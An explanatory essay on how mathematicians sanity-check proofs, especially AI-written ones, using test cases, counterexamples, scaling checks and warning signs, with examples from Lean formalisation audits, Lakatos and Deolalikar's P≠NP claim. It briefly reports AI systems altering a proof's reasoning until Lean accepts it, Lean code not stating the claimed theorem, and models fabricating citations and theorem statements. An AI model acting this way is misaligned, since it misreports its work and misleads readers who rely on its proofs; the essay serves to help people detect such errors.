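# How expert sanity checks catch plausible but wrong reasoning from AI systems

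## What it means to check an argument without a proof checker

A sanity check is a quick test that can show an argument is wrong without verifying every step. Mathematicians routinely try a claim on an example they already understand, or ask whether the same reasoning would also prove something false. They often reject a faulty argument this way before they can find the faulty line. These checks matter more now that AI systems write long, fluent arguments faster than people can read them. Readers usually have to decide whether to rely on an argument without time to go through it line by line, and the quality of the writing is little help because a wrong argument can read as well as a right one.

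### The basic terms

A proof is an argument that derives a claim from accepted assumptions, each step following from what came before. The equation 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), for example, proves in one line that the sum of two even numbers is even. Longer proofs use lemmas, which are intermediate results that the author proves along the way. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes relies on the lemma that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. A counterexample is a case that satisfies a claim's assumptions but not its conclusion, and a single one refutes the claim. The number 2 is a counterexample to "every prime is odd".

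An error is a false step, such as inferring x = 3 from x² = 9, which overlooks −3. A gap is a step that the author has not justified well enough for a reader to check, often introduced with a phrase like "it is easy to see that". Gaps are the more common complaint. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who work for publishers, and heard that referees rarely find outright mistakes but often find passages they cannot follow. One editor called the gap "the natural type of mistake", where the argument seems to the reader to get from one line to the next by a miracle. Authors can close many gaps by adding detail, but not all of them, and a reader cannot always tell which kind they are looking at. When Andrew Wiles submitted his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the referee Nick Katz emailed him a long series of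 questions. Wiles answered them easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw, which Katz had missed when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof. Wiles later repaired the flaw.

A local error is in one particular step. For example, the "proof" that 1 = 2 assumes a = b and later divides by a − b, which is zero. A global error shows in the argument as a whole. Fermat's Last Theorem says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A supposed proof that never uses the condition on n would also apply to n = 2, where 3² + 4² = 5², so a reader can tell it is wrong without finding the bad step.

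Proof validation means reading a purported proof to decide whether it is correct, as a teacher does when marking a student's argument. A journal referee does this too, as Katz did with Wiles's proof, and also judges whether the result deserves publication. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said they spend eight to ten hours on a typical paper, and many said they do not read line by line. They look for the main structure of the argument and spend their time on the parts they expect to be difficult.

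Experts who check an argument without a proof checker use many sanity checks. If someone claims that 348 × 27 = 9,395, the last digit shows a mistake, because 8 × 7 ends in 6, though this check would miss a wrong answer that ends in 6. Readers can also try out a claim or a step on a specific example, called a test case. For the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, the test cases 0, 1 and 2 give the primes 41, 43 and 47, but n = 40 gives 41 × 41, which is a counterexample. A warning sign is a feature that makes an error more likely without showing one, so it is weaker evidence than a counterexample. An editor told Greiffenhagen that in some papers the writing suddenly becomes careless and the level of detail changes, and that he would then want every word checked.

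### Written proofs and formal proofs

All of this concerns proofs that people write for other people. These proofs deliberately leave out routine steps, because a proof with every detail would be too long to take in. In a formal proof, by contrast, a human or machine writes the definitions, the claim and every inference in an artificial language with fixed rules, and a program checks that each inference follows them.

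Many philosophers and mathematicians think a written proof is correct if somebody could, with enough work, turn it into a formal derivation. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, call this the Standard View and reject it as an account of why proofs are valuable. They also review earlier objections, including that mathematicians seldom formalise their proofs and that one written proof can correspond to many formal ones. But they grant that there is something odd about a proof that cannot be formalised. Catching errors requires little more than that concession, which makes a formal check a very strong test.

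Lean, the proof language used in most of the recent AI work, has a large shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a finished proof only if the claim follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms it uses. A user can also ask Lean to list the axioms behind a theorem. Three standard axioms are harmless, but if the list includes sorryAx, the theorem or something it depends on is incomplete, typically because the author left the placeholder "sorry" in place of a proof.

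Lean has stricter procedures for checking proofs from untrusted sources. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official manual, The Lean Language Reference, includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this class. A trusted person first writes a file that contains only the statement to be proved. A tool called comparator then confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, with the same definitions, and can also check the proof with several independently written kernels. Some risk remains. In July 2026 the developers fixed a kernel bug that would have let a malicious program pass off a "proof" of any statement, as described in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

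Lean's developers are responsible for fixing bugs like these. Every user still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one, because Lean can confirm only that the statement has a proof.

### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), has a two-line example. The code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. But the natural numbers in Lean include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. The code still compiles, because compiling it only confirms that the statement is well formed. One test case exposes the error, and Lean's kernel would reject any proof of the statement because it is false. A statement that is accidentally too weak is worse, because it can have a correct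 proof.

Even careful specialists sometimes get the statement wrong when they formalise a theorem. The best evidence of how often comes from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026). The team chose 50 of the 207 papers that the *Annals*, a top journal in pure mathematics, published between 2020 and mid-2026. Over ten months they wrote the main theorems in Lean by hand, without the proofs, and reviewed every statement in depth for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and departures from the paper. They then ran three rounds of AI audit on each file. The audits found nothing of mathematical significance for 32 of the papers, but revealed mistakes in the formalisation for 11, or 22% of the set.

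For the other seven, the fault was in the published paper, which left out an assumption without which the theorem is false. Nearly all of these omissions are trivial. Manjul Bhargava's theorem on random integer polynomials needs n to be at least 3 and fails as stated for n = 2. A 2020 theorem of Petter Brändén and June Huh fails when there are no variables. Human readers supply such conditions without noticing, but Lean checks the statement exactly as written. The prompt for the audits suggested that the models run sanity checks on the formal text by checking special cases of the definitions and trying to prove or disprove special cases of the theorems.

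The 22% is not a general rate, because most of the 50 theorems were ones the team had rated easiest to state, and harder material may well go wrong more often. The team corrected the mistakes before release, and nobody has found another since. By 2 October 2026, outside groups had submitted accepted formal proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. Those 40 are unlikely to be false, though some could still be weaker than the corresponding theorems in the paper.

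Such a mismatch, in which a formal statement does not faithfully capture the intended one, is called a misformalisation. Browning and colleagues point to a larger collection, the Formal Conjectures repository, which on the same October date held 3,604 formalised statements and had merged 511 misformalisation fixes. These numbers do not give an error rate, since one statement can need several fixes. The repository's own account, *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026), reports 291 fixed misformalisations and 7,559 statements, including thousands of small supporting ones. It also reports an audit of 100 statements, which is easier to interpret and found at least 14 that did not match their source. Seven of those had shifted in meaning but remained valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended.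 Only the three weaker statements could have led anyone to credit a system with a result it had not reached.

Some misformalisations come from the translator's mistakes and some from the source, which may be vague or wrong. To catch them early, Firsching and colleagues encourage contributors to state and prove small facts that any correct version of a new definition must satisfy. The repository holds 2,144 of these test statements.

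AI systems now do much of the translation into Lean, and they do it fairly well. In an expert audit of *Paper2Lean* (2026), a system that turns whole research papers into Lean, 473 of 494 items were faithful to the source. All the items had compiled, including the unfaithful ones. Reviewing a translation is harder to delegate to AI. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six language models whether the informal claim matched the Lean code in each of 197 pairs from real projects. The best model was right 82.7% of the time. Some mismatches are openly known. As the Xena post notes, about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did.

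Even when a theorem is stated faithfully in Lean and its proof is accepted, the written argument remains unchecked, because an AI system translating a proof into Lean can change the reasoning until the kernel accepts it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean statement itself came almost unchanged from Formal Conjectures. The theorem can therefore be established while the text that people read remains unverified, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse the method.

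### Where no formal proof exists

Most arguments have no formal version to compile. Formal verification is advancing quickly, as the 40 *Annals* proofs show, but the same team left 157 of the 207 papers for later. Mathlib lacks many of the definitions these papers would need, and theorems in areas such as symplectic geometry are often close to impossible to state in it. Size is also an obstacle. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, which someone has to read to know what the statement means. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and Buzzard could not compile it until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

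Few experts are available to read manuscripts. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) describe mathematics as a social filter that depends on human attention, and fear that a flood of automated manuscripts will overwhelm it. Reading the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release once, at eight to ten hours each, would take between 5,800 and 7,200 hours. That supports their concern, but not their much stronger conclusion that automated proof-solving is a dead end.

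Outside mathematics, arguments such as an engineer's case that a bridge is safe or an economist's case that a tax will raise revenue rest on estimates and on words without fixed definitions. A proof checker such as Lean could check the deductions once somebody had written down the premises, but people usually disagree about the premises themselves. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the mathematician Terence Tao discussed the need for a semi-formal language that would fit the way scientists talk to each other. Until something like it exists, people have to judge such reasoning by reading, testing and questioning it. Oversight methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, still need a judge who can recognise a bad argument.

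Even if experts' quick checks work well on arguments that people write, they may not work as well on arguments from AI systems. Tao, quoted in The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, said that flawed AI proofs often look perfect on the surface, and that their errors are subtle but, once spotted, "really stupid" and of a kind no human would make. This is one expert's impression, and models have changed quickly. A counterexample refutes a claim whoever wrote it. But mathematicians learned their warning signs from other mathematicians' mistakes, and an AI system that makes different kinds of mistakes may not produce the same signs.

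## How test cases expose a flawed proof

Mathematicians have several ways of testing the content of an argument, and many take minutes where a full reading would take days.

### Checks on content

The easiest check is to try the claim on the smallest and most extreme cases that its assumptions allow, such as zero, one, an empty set, or a set in which everything is equal. Authors easily overlook these, as with the two *Annals* theorems that fail when n = 2 and when there are no variables. Looking for a counterexample can also save effort. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a paper that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues asked the mathematicians who supplied the problems how hard each had been. Sucharit Sarkar and his co-authors had needed about an hour to prove that every loop in a certain family of spaces can shrink to a point. They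 then spent two or three hours trying to prove the same for spheres in those spaces, but found a counterexample immediately once they looked for one.

Readers can also work through the whole proof with a familiar example, replacing the general symbols with specific numbers or shapes. The *Journal of Number Theory*'s *Common issues in proofs/disproofs of major conjectures* advises anyone with a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to go through the argument for n = 3 and n = 7. It also tells authors to check that their cases cover every possibility and that a theorem's conditions hold before they use it. Substituting a single number can reveal a violated condition. L'Hôpital's rule, which replaces the top and bottom of a fraction with their derivatives, works only if both tend to zero or both to infinity. Someone who uses it on (x + 1)/(x + 2) as x approaches 0 gets 1, but substituting x = 0 gives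 1/2.

Another check is to ask what else the same argument would prove. In *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof*, the computer scientist Richard Lipton (2010) described using this trick on his own work, where it has led him to abandon several proofs. A proof is wrong if the same argument, perhaps slightly changed, would also establish something false. It is suspect if the argument would also settle a hard open problem, because the method probably isn't that powerful.

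A commenter on Lipton's post told a story about the number theorist Serge Lang. A former student phoned Lang in the middle of the night with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Lang asked which properties of the function the proof used. When he heard the list, he replied that another function has all of those properties but does not satisfy the conclusion, so he could tell that the proof was wrong without reading it.

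Known impossibility results can also expose a flawed proof. A reader can reject a new method for trisecting every angle with straightedge and compass without studying it, because Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that none exists. In complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, theorems called barriers show that certain kinds of argument cannot settle certain questions, so a reader can ask how a new proof avoids them. A proof that would also settle a hard open problem is suspect, though not certainly wrong. The referees of one AI-written solution in First Proof noticed that a slightly weaker form of a key lemma would imply Csóka's conjecture, which is open and probably very hard.

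Signs, sizes and units must also match. A probability cannot be 1.2, and a length cannot equal an area. Even without physical units, a reader can rescale everything in a problem by a factor c and see how each side of a formula changes. One First Proof problem concerned maps between four-dimensional boxes. The first page of one AI-written solution contained two inequalities in which rescaling multiplies the left side by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵. A referee pointed out that neither can hold at every scale, since a large or small enough c reverses it.

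Checks that find a local error locate the mistake more closely than checks that find a global one. Terence Tao discusses this distinction in a short essay, *On "local" and "global" errors in mathematical papers, and how to detect them*, included in Nagoya University's *Links to Tao's blog articles* (2018). A formula with mismatched sizes is a local error or follows from one a few lines earlier. A counterexample to the final claim, or the discovery that the argument would prove something false, shows only that some step is wrong.

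A reader who has a counterexample to a claim can use it to find the mistake in the proof. The counterexample satisfies the claim's assumptions but not its conclusion, so some line of the proof must be the first that is false for it. The mistake is in the step that led to that line. This works only if the reader can tell whether each line is true for the counterexample, so it helps to choose a simple one.

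### Choosing a case that can fail

One of the First Proof problems, from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, shows how much depends on the choice of case. Imagine that several shareholders own a company between them and vote on a proposal. Each votes yes with probability p, independently of the others. Is the probability that the yes voters own at least a fraction p of the shares always at least p? In symbols, the question is for which p

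Pr[w₁v₁ + … + wₘvₘ ≥ p] ≥ p

holds for every choice of weights. The weights w₁, …, wₘ are the shareholdings, which add up to 1, and each vᵢ is 1 for a yes vote and 0 for a no vote.

Suppose someone claims to have proved this for every p up to 1/2. With one shareholder, the probability is exactly p, so the inequality holds. With two equal shareholders, one yes vote is enough, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², which is at least p. The inequality also holds if the two shareholdings are unequal, because the larger owner has more than half the shares and can reach the threshold alone. More generally, it holds whenever anyone owns a fraction p or more, because that person votes yes with probability p. It can therefore fail only if every shareholding is below p, which for p = 0.4 requires at least three shareholders.

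With three equal shareholders and p = 0.4, a single yes vote represents a third of the shares, so at least two shareholders must vote yes. The probability of this is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352. That is less than 0.4, so the claim is false.

It might seem that larger cases would be more demanding, but the same calculation for up to eight equal shareholders shows otherwise:

| Equal shareholders | Yes votes needed at p = 0.4 | Probability of getting them |
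|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.352 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.663 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.456 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.580 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.406 |

Only the case of three falls below 0.4. Someone who skipped it and checked the others up to eight would have found seven cases supporting a false claim.

The choice of p matters just as much. Three equal shareholders give a counterexample for every p strictly between 1/3 and 1/2, but not at either endpoint. At p = 1/3, a single yes vote is enough, and the probability is 19/27 (about 0.70). At p = 1/2, the probability is exactly 0.5, which just meets the requirement. So a reader who follows the usual advice to test extreme values and tries 1/2 finds nothing wrong.

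No other choice of shareholdings would expose the error at 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, the fractions people would naturally try first, because the inequality is true whenever p = 1/k for a whole number k. If each shareholder is assigned at random to one of k groups, some group must own at least 1/k of the shares. All the groups have the same chance of doing so, so each has a chance of at least 1/k. Any one group is chosen in the same way as the yes voters when p = 1/k, so the same bound applies to them.

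Readers can often learn more by testing a case against each step of a proof than against its conclusion alone. Suppose the false proof has three steps. First, the average fraction of shares voting yes is p. Second, a random quantity is at least as large as its average at least half the time. Third, since p is at most 1/2, the probability that the vote reaches its average is at least p. With three equal shareholders and p = 0.4, the average is 0.4, but the probability of reaching it is 0.352 rather than at least 0.5, so the second step is wrong. A single shareholder who votes yes with probability 0.4 also exposes the error, even though the claim holds in that case, because the vote reaches its average only 40% of the time.

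The inequality also fails for every p strictly between 1/2 and 1. For those values, two equal shareholders must both vote yes, and the probability of that is p², which is less than p. One of the AI systems in First Proof proved that the inequality holds for a new family of values, p = 2/k for whole numbers k of at least 6. A reader can check where that proof uses the requirement that k is at least 6. If it never did, the proof would also cover k = 5, which is p = 0.4.

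### Finding the step that breaks

The best-known discussion of how counterexamples bear on proofs is a classroom dialogue by the philosopher Imre Lakatos. In Lakatos (1963), *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, a teacher and pupils discuss a formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V is the number of vertices (corners), E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube, for example, has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811:

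1. Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. V and E stay the same and F falls by one, so V − E + F should now be 1.
2. Draw diagonals across the flat network until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total does not change.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so the total again does not change. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as required.

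One pupil produces a picture frame made of four bars that meet in diagonal joints at the corners. Each bar has four long faces, which makes 16 faces, and each corner has four vertices, which makes 16 vertices. Each bar has four long edges and each joint has four more, which makes 32 edges. Vertices minus edges plus faces is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, so the frame is a counterexample to the formula.

The proof fails for the frame at step 1. Cutting out one face leaves V − E + F at −1, and the proof says that the remaining rubber can be stretched flat, but it can't. On a flat sheet, any closed loop separates an inside from an outside, so cutting along the loop divides the sheet in two. A cut around one bar of the rubber frame leaves the frame in one piece, even with a face missing. Bağçe and Başkent (2009), in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, describe the difference in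 terms of topology, the study of properties that survive stretching. A cube can be inflated into a sphere, whereas the frame has a hole and inflates into a ring doughnut.

The frame should not count as a test if its front and back are each a single flat ring, with no joints at the corners. A ring has two separate boundaries, so it is not a polygon, and this version does not satisfy the assumptions. The formula still seems to hold for it, because there are still 16 vertices but only 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2.

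Lakatos also has a pupil use the cube against step 3. When the cube's network is flat and divided into triangles, it has 8 vertices, 17 edges and 10 triangles. Removing a triangle from the middle takes away a face but no edges or vertices, so the total drops from 1 to 0. The step is therefore false as written, although the formula is true for the cube. Lakatos calls a case that refutes a step, as the cube does, a local counterexample. He calls a case that refutes the claim itself a global counterexample, and the frame is both.

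The teacher first repairs step 3 by requiring that only triangles on the boundary be removed. A pupil then removes eight of the cube's triangles in an order that splits the network in two, which again changes the total. The teacher must now claim that some suitable order exists, which is more plausible than "any order will do" but needs its own proof. Testing the proof on a tetrahedron, the pyramid with four triangular faces, would have exposed none of this, because all three triangles in its flat network are on the boundary.

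Another pupil responds to each counterexample by redefining "polyhedron" to exclude it, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. A classmate sarcastically suggests that he just define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. Restricting a theorem is legitimate if the restriction comes from the proof, as it does when the formula is limited to solids that pass step 1. But a reader whose counterexample prompts a new definition should run the test again on the new version.

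The history suggests that experts can miss a decisive case for a long time. Lakatos reports in his footnotes that Simon Lhuilier published the picture frame in 1812–13, just after Cauchy's proof. Louis Poinsot, a leading geometer, still did not know of it 45 years later. In 1890 Ernest de Jonquières wrote that Cauchy's proof should have removed all doubt in 1811. He knew of the frame but argued that it was not a true polyhedron.

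### Deolalikar's proof that P ≠ NP

In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, released a paper of about 100 pages that he believed proved P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. If P ≠ NP, some problems are quick to check but not quick to solve. According to Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review*, the paper attracted unusual attention because Deolalikar was a published scientist with new ideas. Mathematicians and computer scientists examined it together on blogs and a wiki.

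Deolalikar's argument was about k-SAT. An instance of k-SAT is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of values meets them all. Each condition offers k alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". For k of 3 or more, a fast algorithm for k-SAT would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Deolalikar tried to show that the solutions to large random instances form too complicated a pattern for any fast algorithm to produce.

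XOR-SAT, a much easier problem, has similar patterns. Each of its conditions requires an odd number, or an even number, of certain variables to be true. If exactly one of x and y is true, and exactly one of y and z is true, then x and z must be equal. A computer can combine conditions like this to eliminate one variable after another, as in solving simultaneous equations, so XOR-SAT is in P. An argument that relied only on the pattern of solutions would wrongly show that XOR-SAT is hard as well. Avi Wigderson, Ryan Williams and others raised the same concern about 2-SAT, which is also in P. Lipton explained that it would not be enough for Deolalikar to cite results that hold only for larger k, because his proof had to use that restriction in an essential way.

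Williams also made the objection using only k-SAT, as Lipton (2010) describes in *The P≠NP "Proof" Is One Week Old*. The method starts with an instance that has a solution and reverses every mention of each variable that is true in that solution. For example, the conditions "x or y or z" and "not x or y or z" have the solution x true, y false, z true. Reversing x and z gives "not x or y or not z" and "x or y or not z", and setting all three variables to false meets both. The new instance's solutions have the same pattern as the original's, with the same distances between them. But an algorithm can solve every instance of this kind by setting all variables to false, so the pattern alone cannot show that an instance is hard.

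Deolalikar replied that XOR-SAT was not a problem for his proof because its solutions have a short description (few independent parameters specify them), while solutions to 9-SAT and beyond do not. A commenter objected that this was circular. If k-SAT were in P, its solutions might also have a short description that nobody had found, so Deolalikar seemed to be assuming that k-SAT was hard in order to prove it. Scott Aaronson argued in *The ethics of scientific betting* that anyone who had really proved P ≠ NP could explain immediately why the proof fails for XOR-SAT.

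None of this identified a false line in the proof, but others were looking for one. On 12 August, Lipton (2010) published a letter from Neil Immerman, an expert on the logic that Deolalikar used, in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?* Deolalikar had represented fast algorithms by logical formulas that a computer evaluates in stages. Immerman wrote that Deolalikar had falsely asserted that no stage depends on the order of the input's elements, and that every such formula can be rewritten to build up only sets of single elements, rather than sets of pairs or longer lists. Formulas restricted in these ways describe only part of P, so Deolalikar could at best have shown that k-SAT lies outside that part.

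Two days later Tao traced what he considered the fundamental problem to the proof's idea of a short description. A fast computation may add extra variables to the original ones, and the full set can have a short description even if the original variables alone do not. Commenters concluded that Deolalikar had in effect considered the full set for fast algorithms but only the original variables for k-SAT, so he did not get the contradiction he needed.

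One commenter compared the paper to the blueprint for a revolutionary car. In this analogy, Immerman had found serious wiring faults in the engine, and the inventor replied that he could use a simpler engine. The XOR-SAT objection was like discovering that, according to the blueprint, the car would run equally well on tap water. Tao then found that the fuel was going to a different part of the car. The analogy shows why a global error is harder to patch than a local one. Deolalikar revised the logic in response to the criticism, but he still had to explain XOR-SAT in the new version.

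Experts have long used comparison with easier problems to test claimed P≠NP proofs. In *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, Aaronson called it probably the most important sanity check and was "pretty sure" that it had refuted every attempt he had seen. This is one expert's recollection, and because none of those attempts was correct, it cannot show how often the check would wrongly cast doubt on a correct proof.

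### What these checks can miss

A false claim can pass many tests, especially if the tests resemble each other. Leonhard Euler, who discovered the polyhedron formula, tried it on prisms, pyramids and other solids, and at first wrote that its truth in so many cases left no doubt. These solids can all be inflated into spheres, so they could not have exposed the problem with the frame. Aaronson likewise warns in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* that a paper can pass all ten of his tests and still be wrong, so somebody may have to read it.

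Sometimes a claim passes every test and may well be true, but nobody can prove it. Milojević and Sudakov suspect that the shareholder inequality holds for every p up to 1/3, but they could prove it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. A full proof might be about as hard as the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a problem almost 40 years old that was still only partly solved in June 2026. No list of calculated cases can cover the infinitely many ways to divide the shares.

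A failed test can also make a proof look worse than it is. Lakatos notes that Euler gave up one of his proofs of the polyhedron formula after noticing a difficulty in it. Lhuilier later repaired the proof with what he called a "trifling observation". Lipton's example of a proof that proves too much was also repairable. He imagined a mathematician, Alice, who tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis using a lemma that the zeta function's "non-trivial" zeros are symmetric about a certain vertical line. Her argument for the lemma never uses the word "non-trivial", so it would also apply to the trivial zero at −2 and put another zero at 3, where there is none. Lipton concluded that Alice must rethink the lemma, but his readers pointed out that it is true and has a known proof. She could therefore replace her faulty argument for it and leave the rest of her proof unchanged.

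A failed test does not show how much of a proof can be saved. Tao asked three separate questions about Deolalikar's paper: whether minor changes would make it a proof, whether major changes would, and whether its general strategy could prove anything of interest about the difficulty of problems. By 15 August the participants had largely settled on "no" for the first two and "most probably no" for the third. They still disagreed about individual flaws. Lipton thought the mistakes in the logic could be fatal, while one commenter believed that Deolalikar could fix everything except the confusion over short descriptions.

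Some claims have no cases that are useful to compute. One example is a claim that an object of a certain kind exists, since one failed candidate does not rule out the others. P ≠ NP is difficult to test because a computer could in principle store all the answers for inputs of any fixed size in a table, so results on finitely many instances cannot show whether a problem becomes hard as the inputs grow. Readers have to test the reasoning on related problems instead, as they did with XOR-SAT.

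Nobody can test a claim whose terms have no definite meaning. Deolalikar never defined what he meant by the number of parameters needed to describe a set of solutions. A commenter who worked on the statistical physics of such problems had "no idea what he means exactly", and pointed out that in one sense a short description always exists, because the list of conditions is one. Another commenter thought Deolalikar would probably have found the problem himself before sharing the paper if he had written down a precise definition.

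## Warning signs that make experts distrust a proof

Before starting any of these tests, experts often decide whether a paper deserves the time by using what mathematicians call the smell test, a fast overall judgement, based on warning signs and experience, of whether something is wrong. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, compare it to "code smell", the programmers' term for features of a program that suggest trouble before anyone has found a bug. They think experienced mathematicians form this impression, perhaps subconsciously, well before they check individual steps.

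The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the best-known list of such signs after declining to read a paper. In January 2008, several people asked him about a preprint that claimed a fast method for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. He replied that he had no time to read all such papers and that this one somehow did not cross his "plausibility threshold". Three commenters thought the paper looked good, but the author retracted the claim after a bug was found.

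Aaronson posted ten signs that a claimed breakthrough is wrong, to help readers decide in ten minutes or less whether a supposed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. A reader who is too strict may dismiss a genius, while a lenient one will lose a great deal of time to cranks' papers. The signs only help readers choose what to read, and Aaronson wrote that a paper with one or more of them is not necessarily wrong. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible*, a blog post from around 2011, likewise offers its tests as an initial screen.

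### Signs of form

Five of Aaronson's signs are matters of form, which a reader can notice without following the mathematics. The authors do not use TeX, the typesetting system nearly all mathematicians use. They hardly refer to earlier work. They spend pages on standard definitions, or on the deep philosophical implications of their result. They switch to weasel words by the end, with an abstract that promises a proof and a conclusion that uses phrases like "seems to work".

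Aaronson guessed that distrusting any paper not written in TeX is enough to catch at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. The exceptions he knew of, whose work was right even though they didn't use TeX, were David Deutsch and Lov Grover, both pioneers of quantum computing. Dylan Thurston, commenting on Aaronson's post, added the topologist Clifford Taubes.

These habits were useful warning signs, though none of them makes a theorem false. People learn a field's conventions and its mathematics together, from the same teachers, so an author who didn't know the conventions had probably missed some of the mathematics too. Now anyone can use a language model to follow the conventions without having had the training.

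The TeX test has therefore lost most of its value. *The AI Research Assistant* (Bui-Thanh, 2026), which describes working with Claude and ChatGPT on formulas for numerical integration, lists preparing TeX documents among the things the systems did very well. Padding is also a poor warning sign. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that research papers written by language models were shorter than those written by people, with shorter sentences and paragraphs. A model may still define terms that experts already know or praise the practical consequences of a minor lemma, but a user can usually stop this with one line in the prompt.

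Missing references are a warning sign that a prompt can easily remove. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), researchers tested models on randomly sampled conjectures, and the models supplied citations when the prompt asked for them. But the citations may not support the proof, so a reader has to open the cited papers to check. *QED* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents for writing proofs, reports that without a dedicated checker, a high percentage of the citations in research-level proofs by Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 were flawed. The models made up theorem statements, credited results to the wrong source and cited papers that did not contain the claim.

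Weasel words seem to be rare in AI proofs. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of graded AI proofs, only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included an admission that the model could not solve the problem. All but five of those came from OpenAI's o3. Admitting failure is not quite the same as hedging, and the models are now old, but a reader who relied on signs of doubt in the text would have missed most of these errors.

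In 2010 Aaronson wrote a second list, for papers claiming to prove P ≠ NP, which adds two more warning signs in how a paper is written. One is that the paper is not organised into lemmas, theorems and proofs, a structure that makes bugs much easier to find. The other is that it lacks a coherent overview of how the proof gets past the obstacles that stopped earlier attempts. Deolalikar's paper had an overview, but Aaronson reread its paragraphs and still could not picture how the proof was supposed to work. A language model can write a clear overview of almost anything, including a proof that does not do what the overview describes.

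### Signs of content

The other five signs in the 2008 list require a reader who understands the claim. Two of them are quick versions of tests described above. One is that the approach would also prove something much stronger, perhaps something false. The other is that it conflicts with a known impossibility result. Aaronson once spent four months proving a limit on how fast a quantum computer can find two inputs with the same output. After that, he could reject papers that violated the limit without reading them.

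Such conflicts are just as damaging in an AI-written paper. But Aaronson added that people who write bad papers never discuss the problem, and this may no longer be true. A model trained on the literature can generate text that cites the impossibility result and states that the proof avoids it. The reader still has to check that claim, because a mention of the right theorem doesn't show that the claim is true.

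Another sign is that the authors do not understand the question. Aaronson had seen people mistake a technical statement about classes of problems for a claim about psychology. People who make such mistakes usually also misuse the vocabulary, but a language model uses it fluently. Its misunderstanding may show only when a reader compares what it proved with the problem it was given. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (March 2026) reports that Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers of First Proof, almost wanted to say of AI errors that no human who knew what all the words meant would make them.

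A paper is also suspect if it goes straight into technical details without presenting a new idea. If manipulating formulas and applying standard methods could solve a famous problem, Aaronson reasoned, somebody would almost certainly have solved it already. This assumes that people have tried the routine methods about as hard as anyone can. An AI system can carry out longer calculations and try more combinations than a person has the patience for, so the lack of an obvious new idea is weaker evidence against an AI proof than against a human one. Odd-looking proofs can also be correct. Klowden and Tao mention that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that were full of redundant or inexplicable steps but all passed formal verification.

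The last sign is that the techniques seem too "wimpy" for the problem. In Aaronson's analogy, a friend in Boston blindfolds you, drives you around for twenty minutes and announces that you are in Beijing. You see Chinese signs and pagoda roofs, but after such a short drive you are probably in Chinatown. He called this the slipperiest of the ten tests and often the decisive one.

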